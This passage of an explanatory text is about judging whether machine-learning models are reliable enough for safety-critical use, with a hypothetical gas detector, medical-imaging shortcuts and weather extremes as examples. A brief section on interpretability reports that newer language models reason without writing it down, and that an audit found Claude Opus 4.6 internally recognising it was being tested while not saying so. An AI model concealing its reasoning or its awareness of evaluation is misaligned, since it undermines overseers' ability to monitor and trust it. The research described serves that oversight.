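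Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image networks are this flexible. In a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a frog might be labeled "truck". A network with 1.65 million parameters still reproduced 100 percent of the training labels, but it scored 9.8 percent on new photographs, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also scored 100 percent in training but 86 percent on new photographs, so the training score alone did not show whether it had learned anything that applied to new photographs.

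A larger network fitted 95 percent of the random labels on a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories, even though the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for the task. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. The larger network still fitted about 90 percent of the random labels when the researchers used several techniques meant to discourage memorizing.

The result undermines a common theoretical argument for trusting a trained model. Many theorems about performance on new data use a quantity called Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a type of model can match random labels:

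$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\, h(x_i)\right]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the supremum is the value for the model $h$ that best matches these random signs. If the result is close to 0, the theorems guarantee that performance in training will carry over to new cases from the same source. Zhang and colleagues expect a value of about 1 for their networks, which is too high for the theorems to guarantee anything. They also proved that a simple two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can reproduce any labels for $n inputs of $d$ numbers each. For 1,000 inputs of 50 sensor readings each, the network needs only 2,050 parameters.

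Later work has added detail but not solved the puzzle. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels can help it learn a real task afterwards, so the network must pick up something about the images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the observation that the learning algorithm has no simple class of models to choose from "yet generalizes well".

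An assessor should therefore give almost no weight to a training score. A score on held-out data, which the developers keep out of training, is much better evidence, because the two networks scored 86 and 10 percent on such data. But held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so the hypothetical detector that checks the sensor mode would still get a perfect score.

### Equal scores, different behavior

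Many models can get the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return any of these models and the data and settings don't determine which. They tested for this by training the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the parameters' starting values.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier. In another, they adapted a larger model, already trained on 300 million images, to the same task 30 times. They tested all the copies on altered or unusual images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

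| Test images | 50 copies of the standard model | 30 copies of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The drop in average accuracy is due to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The growing spread in accuracy between copies shows underspecification. Copies with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images differed by several points on pixelated ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on the altered images. Extensive pretraining raised accuracy on every set of images, but it also increased the spread on images with altered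 contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical model meant for real use. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies performed alike on the four types of camera in the training data but diverged on a fifth. The probabilities from two of the copies matched actual frequencies almost equally well on the four familiar types, but quite differently on the fifth. A hospital with the fifth type would have received a better or worse model depending on a random number used in training.

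If the training data contain no leaks in frost, copies of the gas company's detector could differ in the same way during a cold spell. The sensor mode, however, predicts the label perfectly in the invented records, so every copy might learn to use it, and all would fail together. D'Amour and colleagues separate these cases because they have different remedies. Developers can select a good model without losing accuracy on the ordinary test when the data don't distinguish it from a bad one, but they have to change the data or the task when a bad model fits the data better.

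### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model takes a shortcut when it predicts a label from a feature that accompanies that label in the data but isn't reliably connected with it elsewhere. Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

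A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) achieved an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Much of its apparent skill came from distinguishing the two hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34 percent of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with about 1 percent at NIH, so ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified an X-ray's hospital system from the image with over 99.9 percent accuracy. The pneumonia model's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

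Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by drawing 10,000 patients from each of the two systems and varying how common pneumonia was in each group. Making it about ten times as common in one group as in the other improved the model's score on new patients from the same mixture, but not on patients from Indiana. Performance elsewhere fell significantly in three of five comparisons, so the study doesn't show that models always get worse in new settings. The Indiana estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only 39 pneumonia cases.

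A more extreme case arose during the pandemic, when many developers trained models to detect COVID-19 using positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The model lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

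Editing the images revealed part of the reason the model generalized poorly. X-rays carry a small marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the image sources. Replacing the marker on a negative image with one from a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. A simpler neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, generalized no better.

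DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a model at new hospitals can fail to reveal a shortcut. If men have the disease more often than women, and a network can infer a patient's sex from an X-ray, it can score well at every hospital without detecting any sign of disease in the lungs.

Later studies suggest that better data help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each respond to one kind of artifact, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate sick patients from healthy ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 dataset from computer scientists, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The absence of these shortcuts doesn't rule out other causes of failure. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*,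 Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a more recent set of X-rays from the same institution.

Medical treatment can also leave signs that a model uses as a shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a drain, to remove the air, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) shows that models for detecting collapsed lungs perform worse when the test excludes images with drains. Patients without a drain are the ones who still need the diagnosis, just as the invented detector is needed before anyone has switched the sensor mode.

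### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A model can be dangerous even if its predictions are right. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

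Another model, trained on the same data as the neural network, produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, along with others they could not see, and decided not to use it on patients.

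The rule correctly predicted what happens to asthma patients under the usual treatment. It would have caused deaths only if a hospital had used it to withhold that treatment. A doctor could see the problem by reading the rule, but counting the rule's errors on past records would not have revealed it. Records from a new hospital would probably have confirmed the rule, since other hospitals also give these patients extra care.

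Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on similar data that doctors could read and correct:

$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one factor, such as age, and the second sum contains a limited number of terms for pairs of factors. Asthma again had a negative term, but a doctor could see that term and change it. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly above that of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

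### Should high-stakes models be interpretable?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. These models have a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. She argues that they need not be less accurate, contrary to widespread belief. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform almost equally well when the data are tables of meaningful quantities.

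Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. Their most accurate models ended up being simple.

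She also discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge who knows something that isn't on the form can't tell how much it should change the score.

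Underspecification gives Rudin's claim some support. If a large number of models fit the data equally well, one of them may well be simple.

Rudin's argument is strong for tables of measurements but much weaker for camera images. Opaque models do better on images and language, and no short list of rules can find a pedestrian in a photograph. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can still build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. She writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes application that required a complete black box, but the fields she lists are healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, and do not include driving.

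The hypothetical gas detector is a good candidate for an interpretable model because its inputs are physical quantities from a limited number of sensors. The company should at least try such a model first. With only 200 recorded leaks, it couldn't distinguish a model that misses one leak in 1,000 from one that misses two, so it would have little evidence that an opaque model was worth the loss of readability.

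The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demanding an explanation can get in the way of better care, and that careful testing for a specific use matters more. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments based on plausible but false theories.

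London's argument works well when someone can run such a test. A clinical trial measures what happens to patients when doctors follow the treatment, so a trial of the pneumonia model would have exposed the asthma rule, but only by harming patients. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but an X-ray model may depend on the local scanner, so its trial results may not apply elsewhere. Trials also need enough outcomes to count. Aspirin's effect on headaches shows up in a few hundred patients, but a trial of the hypothetical detector would take 150 years. The argument is therefore weakest for the rare disasters that matter most in a chemical plant.

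### Can statistics alone establish reliability?

Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that statistics alone cannot establish how reliable a model is. However much data people collect, infinitely many models fit it, and for any possible answer to a new case, some of those models give that answer. With a flexible network, for example, a developer could add the desired answer to the training data and the network would fit that too. Every estimate of a model's error therefore relies on assumptions that the data don't supply, such as the rule of three's assumption that future leaks will resemble the tested ones.

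Scorzato accepts that ordinary science has the same problem. Physicists tested Newton's laws for two centuries before they discovered that the laws don't always hold. But he thinks the assumptions behind a neural network differ in number and kind. A physical theory has few parameters, and scientists check them against evidence from many fields. Measurable quantities usually define the range where the theory applies, so an engineer can tell when a case is outside it. Nobody knows which details of a neural network's training affect its predictions, so Scorzato counts all of its initial parameters and training data among its assumptions. People can't review that many, and he concludes that they can't plausibly assess the network's reliability without interpretability.

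The logical part of this argument is hard to dispute. The conclusion about interpretability is less certain, because a simple model can also rest on a false assumption, as the readable asthma rule did. Test results are still useful if someone is willing to state and defend the assumption that connects them to future use. Scorzato also exempts uses where someone checks each output independently, such as when chemists test a material that a model has suggested, but he notes that such checks are often impractical in safety-critical systems that must respond in real time.

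### What explanation tools show

Developers who need an opaque model often add a tool meant to explain its outputs. For images, the usual tool is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the result. The simplest version calculates $|\partial h(x)/\partial x_i|$, the size of the change in the model's output $h$ relative to a tiny change in pixel $i$. Another type of tool fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs and presents the simple model as the explanation.

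Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. It can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through them. Saliency maps show which part of an image a network is sensitive to, but not what it does with that part. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one picture of a dog.

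In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, which destroys everything the network has learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. Other methods, including the simple gradient, passed the test.

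*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a harder test of explanation tools. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artifacts in training images to produce models with a known shortcut, then checked whether the tools revealed it. The tools were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially when the artifact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some tools also indicated a shortcut in models that had none.

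When a map highlights part of a lung, a doctor tends to assume that the model found the same sign of disease there that a doctor would. The map can't confirm this, so *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) advises hospitals to rely on thorough validation instead of explanations of the model's output for individual patients.

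DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, call explanation tools a prerequisite for using a model on patients. Their own study shows how the two positions are compatible. Saliency maps drew their attention to the side markers, but swapping the markers showed that they mattered. Explanation tools are useful for suggesting what to test, but a reasonable-looking map is not a good reason to trust the model.

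### Reading a network's internals

Some researchers try to understand the network itself by studying its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They try to identify parts with a recognizable function and work out how these parts combine. If they could do this completely, an engineer could state the network's mechanism and test it.

The leading groups have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team announced in December 2025 that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with a direct practical use. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but found a complete account difficult to achieve.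 The team now favors work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey also explains why this work is becoming more urgent. Language models often write out intermediate reasoning, which people can read for signs of trouble, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its predecessors.

Translating activations into ordinary language has been more successful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favors informative descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6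 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses such tools to help monitor deployed models, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

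This research helps a safety assessor find faults more than rule them out. One clear case of a detector responding to the sensor mode would refute the claim that it responds only to gas. Confirming the claim would mean showing that nothing else in the network can affect the alarm, which requires something close to the complete account that the researchers no longer pursue as their main goal.

### Checks an assessor can run

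An assessor can learn a good deal about a model's mechanism from the outside, for example by breaking down its results by subgroup. Suppose the invented detector catches 196 of 200 recorded leaks, but all four it misses are among the ten that happened in frost. Ten leaks give only a rough estimate of the miss rate in frost (the 95 percent confidence interval is 12 to 74 percent), but even 12 percent is over 100 times the target.

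If a model is tested on enough subgroups, it will seem to do badly on one of them by chance. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this when they compared copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. They shuffled the patients' skin types at random and measured how often the copies then varied as much within a group as they had with the real skin types. The variation for one skin type was probably real, but for another it was consistent with chance.

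Data from new sites are a stronger test than a random sample from familiar ones. The gas company could train its detector on 150 plants and test it on the other 50, which have had about 50 leaks in ten years. Catching all 50 leaks would only show that the miss rate is below about 6 percent, but the test could reveal a shortcut that works at some plants and not at others, because such a shortcut could cause many misses. It would not reveal that the detector relies on the sensor mode if staff at all the plants switch the mode after a leak.

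To check whether the detector relies on the sensor mode, the engineers can take the 200 recorded leaks, change only the mode back to normal, and run the detector again. If it now misses 150 of them, it doesn't respond to gas alone. They need a control, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped, because an unnatural combination of values could by itself change the detector's output. Tests like this cover only the alterations someone tries, while a formal proof can sometimes cover every alteration within a stated range.

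Comparing several retrained copies requires no labels at all. When two copies disagree about whether a reading is a leak, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the readings, their error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ satisfy

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{d}{2}$$

If two copies of the detector disagree on 20 percent of simulated leaks in frost, they miss at least 10 percent on average, because one copy misses each leak they disagree on. Agreement between copies is much weaker evidence that they are right. In the experiment with 50 image classifiers, pairs of copies disagreed on 51 percent of the images with objects in unusual settings, which implies an average error rate of at least 25 percent. The actual rate was 74 percent, because the copies often made mistakes on the same images.

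All these checks are more convincing if the assessor writes down beforehand which results to expect and which would count against the model. Otherwise the assessor can easily explain away poor results in a subgroup or choose alterations that the model happens to handle well. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no analysis plan made in advance.

A good prediction is one that at least one of the suspected mechanisms would fail. Suppose the company suspects that its detector depends on the sensor mode and would catch only half of the leaks if the mode were set to normal. The engineers set the mode to normal in the records of 20 leaks and predict that the detector will catch them all. A detector that responds to gas and misses one leak in 1,000 has a 98 percent chance of doing so, compared with about one in a million for a detector that depends on the mode. Success would therefore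 multiply the odds of the gas explanation over the mode explanation by roughly a million. Running the same test on 20 unaltered leaks would multiply them by about one, because both detectors would catch nearly all of them. The altered test separates only these two explanations, however. A detector that responds to a voltage change that accompanies most leaks would also pass.

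## Estimating the probability and size of extreme events

A detector that responds to gas, and not to a coincidental pattern in its training data, can still be badly wrong about how likely a rare event is. The hypothetical gas company needs this probability to decide when to shut down a plant. It also needs to know how much damage the event could do.

### A few events can dominate the total

Some kinds of events can each do only limited harm. AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, so the total number of victims depends on all the attacks rather than a few large ones. A fire spreads from tree to tree, so the few largest fires may account for most of the forest destroyed, and a guess about the size of the next one can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Statisticians call the distribution of shark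 attack sizes thin-tailed and that of fire sizes heavy-tailed.

Suppose a leak costs the hypothetical company $1 million on average. Let $x$ be the cost in millions. A thin-tailed (exponential) distribution and a heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution with this average are

$$P(\text{cost} > x) = e^{-x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{cost} > x) = \left(\frac{0.2}{x}\right)^{1.25} \text{ for } x \ge 0.2$$

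| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all leaks cost less than | $690,000 | $350,000 |
| Chance that a leak costs over $10 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 133 |
| Chance that a leak costs over $100 million | about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | 1 in 2,400 |
| Share of expected cost from the worst 1 percent of leaks | 5.6% | 40% |
| Share of expected cost from the worst 0.1 percent | 0.8% | 25% |

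In the heavy-tailed case, the worst 0.1 percent of leaks account for a quarter of the expected cost. A company with 20 leaks a year has an 82 percent chance of seeing no such leak in ten years. The average cost in its records would then be about $750,000, a quarter below the true average. The typical leak is also cheaper than in the thin-tailed case, so the more dangerous distribution looks milder when judged by ordinary leaks.

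### Small probabilities are hard to check

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. To check a stated leak probability of $10^{-4}$, the company has to collect readings to which the model assigned about this probability and count the leaks among them. It needs about 100,000 such readings to expect ten leaks. If it finds exactly ten, the 95 percent interval for the true probability runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. If the model assigns this probability to one leak in ten, collecting ten such leaks takes five years.

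Developers often summarize calibration as the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. They group the outputs by stated probability, measure the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's size. Suppose the invented detector gives a probability of $10^{-4}$ to 10,000 readings a year whose true probability of a leak is $10^{-3}$. It then predicts one leak among them, but ten occur, half of the company's yearly total. Because these readings are only 10,000 out of 105 million, the error adds less than one ten-millionth to the average gap.

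The usual scoring rules have a similar weakness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If the true probability is $p$ and the model's estimate is $q$, the expected score is worse than the best possible by $(p-q)^2$. The penalty for estimating $10^{-4}$ when the truth is $10^{-3}$ is therefore about $8 \times 10^{-7}$, while the penalty for estimating 60 percent for a fair coin is 0.01, over 12,000 times as large. The logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities, but its penalties for the same two errors still differ by a factor of about 15 (0.0014 and 0.020). The first error matters more in a safety decision, because it would keep a plant running that should shut down above $10^{-4}$.

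A plain error rate is worse still, since it rewards a detector that never raises an alarm. Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, propose dividing the error rate by the probability that an event or an alarm occurs:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{miss or false alarm})}{P(\text{event or alarm})}$$

A detector that never raises an alarm then scores 1, the worst value, and one that always raises an alarm scores almost 1. This score no longer rewards ignoring rare events, but it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The hypothetical detector that catches 99.9 percent of leaks and has 5,256 false alarms for each real leak scores 0.9998, almost the worst value, even though it is worth having if a missed leak is as bad as 10,000 false shutdowns.

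Another remedy is to report results for extreme cases separately. Watson (2022), in *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes*, recommends this because errors on extreme cases barely affect statistics for a whole dataset. He also notes that many studies call an event "extreme" if it happens every 10 to 100 days. But scoring a model only on the days when an extreme event occurred rewards exaggeration, because a forecaster who predicts disaster every day does well on those days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. They can avoid it by fixing a threshold in advance and scoring every day's predicted probability of exceeding it.

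### Extrapolating beyond the largest value on record

Extreme value theory uses the largest recorded events to estimate how often still larger ones will occur. Suppose one of the invented plants has a storage tank whose pressure rises above 10 bar once a year on average, and the engineers have recorded the peak each time for 30 years. A theorem from the 1970s says that, for a wide range of distributions, the amount $y$ by which such peaks exceed a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

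$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly larger ones become rare. If $\xi$ is negative, the excess cannot be larger than $\sigma/|\xi|$. If it is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, a thin tail. If it is positive, the tail is heavy. (The heavy-tailed leak costs have a shape of 0.8.) With one exceedance a year, the level that the pressure exceeds once in $T$ years on average lies above the threshold by

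$$y_T = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(T^{\xi} - 1\right)$$

or $\sigma \ln T$ if the shape is zero. Let the scale be 1 bar, and suppose the tank bursts at 20 bar.

| Shape $\xi$ | 1,000-year level above the threshold | 1,000-year pressure | How often the pressure reaches 20 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.7 bar | 13.7 bar | never (the limit is 15 bar) |
| 0 | 6.9 bar | 16.9 bar | once in 22,000 years |
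| 0.2 | 14.9 bar | 24.9 bar | once in 243 years |

If the company tolerates one burst in 10,000 years, the tank is safe with either of the first two shapes, but with the third it bursts about 40 times too often. Thirty peaks are too few to distinguish reliably between these shapes. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ peaks, which is 0.18 for 30 peaks when the shape is near zero. An estimate of zero would have a 95 percent interval from about −0.36 to 0.36, which is wider than the range in the table. Even if the engineers know the scale exactly, the 1,000-year level ranges from 2.5 to 31 bar above the threshold across that interval.

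Reducing the standard error to 0.1, so that shapes of 0 and 0.2 lie two standard errors apart, would take about 100 years of records. The engineers could lower the threshold to get more peaks, but the theorem applies only to high thresholds, so they would be drawing conclusions about extremes from ordinary fluctuations. Pooling records from different plants is more promising. If all 200 plants had an identical tank, 30 years of records would provide 6,000 peaks and a standard error of about 0.013. Pooling helps only if the tanks are alike, their peaks are independent, and future peaks have the same causes as past ones. The last condition matters because even thousands of peaks from normal operation carry no information about a runaway chemical reaction that has never happened.

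A learned component also extrapolates, but its rule for doing so is implicit in the form of the model. Watson cites research arguing that neural networks built from one common type of unit generally continue in a straight line beyond their data, and another study in which networks predicted constant values. Random forests cannot predict a value beyond those in their training data. The generalized Pareto distribution has the advantage of expressing its assumption about extrapolation in one number, whose error engineers can calculate.

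### The test case of weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether learned models can handle extremes, because records are long and physics-based forecasts are a strong baseline. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, a dataset that combines observations with a physical model. Their average accuracy is now often better than that of physics-based forecasts.

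Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any period containing a Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone. They tested both on 20 Category 5 storms, in which the central pressure falls below 970 hectopascals. The version trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When its forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

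Removing a random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones, did no harm, so the loss of data as such did not cause the failure. The problem did not show up in the usual scores, because all versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones. The training data without strong cyclones still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these form by a different physical process and did not help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, however, the model could still forecast intensification there, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

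Machine learning models can sometimes perform well on events more extreme than any in their training data. Watson (2023), in *Machine learning applications for weather and climate predictions need greater focus*, describes a test of two related networks that add detail to coarse maps of cyclone rainfall. The training data excluded the 100 storms with the heaviest rain. Both networks did well on ordinary storms, but on the 100 extreme ones, one still did well and the other made large errors. Testing on ordinary storms therefore did not show which network would fail on extreme ones.

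Physics-based models did better than AI models in early tests on real record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based forecast, on local records for heat, cold and wind. The 2020 data alone included 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. Most of the AI models were more accurate on average, but HRES was more accurate on records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old record.

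Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, attribute much of this result to the type of forecast. The AI models in the earlier comparison gave a single value and were trained to minimize squared error, which favors predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30 percent chance of 40 degrees and a 70 percent chance of 32, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 34.4 degrees, so the model does not predict 40. HRES simulates one possible future, so it can predict 40.

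Wessel and colleagues therefore used land temperatures from 2022 to compare AI models that produce many possible futures with the physics-based ensemble from the same European forecasting center. For record heat three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24 percent better than the physics ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 percent of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. There were 0.97 times as many records as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, and 1.48 times as many as the physics ensemble's implied. This check of calibration in the tail was possible because one year contained almost 800,000 record cases, although many were neighboring places in the same heatwave. The gas company's 20 leaks are too few for such a check.

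The ranking depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the physics center's own analysis. ERA5 contains 622,799 records for the same year, and only about half or fewer of the records in either dataset also appear in the other. Measured against ERA5, the physics ensemble predicted records better than the AI models at some forecast times. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, but the advantage for WeatherNext 2 was smaller, at 10 to 19 percent. The study covers one year and one variable.

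AI models have improved forecasts of tropical cyclones' paths more clearly than forecasts of their strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90 percent of 41 storms, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. However, it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics ensemble was closer. The test used only storms that had occurred, so it did not measure false alarms. An earlier evaluation that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, by DeMaria and colleagues (2024), also found that AI models were competitive on storm paths but substantially underestimated intensity.

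These successes don't contradict the failure Sun and colleagues produced. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data, whereas operational models are trained on them. A cyclone's path also depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare, so a model can predict the path of an unprecedented storm even if it can't predict its strength. Temperatures that break a local record have often occurred elsewhere. A July temperature that London has never had may be common in Spain, and a model can learn from similar weather there, as FourCastNet did from cyclones in another ocean. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still be limited in extrapolating beyond their training data.

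A model's good record on rare events is therefore a reason to trust it when its training data contain physically similar events of the same strength. For the gas company, data on ruptured pipes at other companies' plants would be more useful than data on thousands of additional small leaks.

### Training for the worst cases

To penalize errors by their consequences, as Agrell and colleagues recommend, developers need a measure of risk to use in training. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. For a share $\tau$ of worst cases and a loss $L$, it is

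$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \min_{v}\left\{v + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - v,\, 0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $v$ is the threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest, and losses below it have no effect. The two invented pressure models described earlier have the same average squared error. Model A is always wrong by 1 bar, and model B is wrong by 10 bar once in 100 estimates. For the worst 5 percent of cases, model A's CVaR is 1 and model B's is $100/5 = 20$, so training on CVaR would select model A.

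CVaR's main weakness is that it relies on the part of the data with the fewest examples. The worst 5 percent of the company's 200 recorded leaks is ten leaks. Like any reweighting, CVaR also does not account for leaks missing from the records.

Training on CVaR also distorts probabilities. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two outcomes whose true probabilities are 80 and 20 percent. With the logarithmic score and a threshold of 0.5, the best prediction under the CVaR objective is about 61 and 39 percent. This reduces the loss when the unlikely outcome happens from 1.61 to 0.93, but raises the average loss by 17 percent, from 0.50 to 0.59. The predicted 39 percent overstates how often the unlikely outcome occurs. If plant operators compared such a prediction with a shutdown threshold that already reflects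 the harm of a miss, they would count that harm twice.

### Using a set of probabilities

CVaR protects against bad outcomes when the probabilities are known, but not against errors in the probabilities themselves. Löhr and colleagues address such errors with credal sets, which contain every probability that is reasonably consistent with the data. One way to build such a set is to keep every probability under which the observed data are at least, say, 5 percent as likely as under the best-fitting one. If a car has crossed a stretch of road $k$ times without a crash, a crash probability $p$ stays in the set if $(1-p)^k \ge 0.05$. This gives an upper limit of about $3/k$, the same as the rule of three. After 30 safe crossings, the set runs from 0 to about 9.5 percent.

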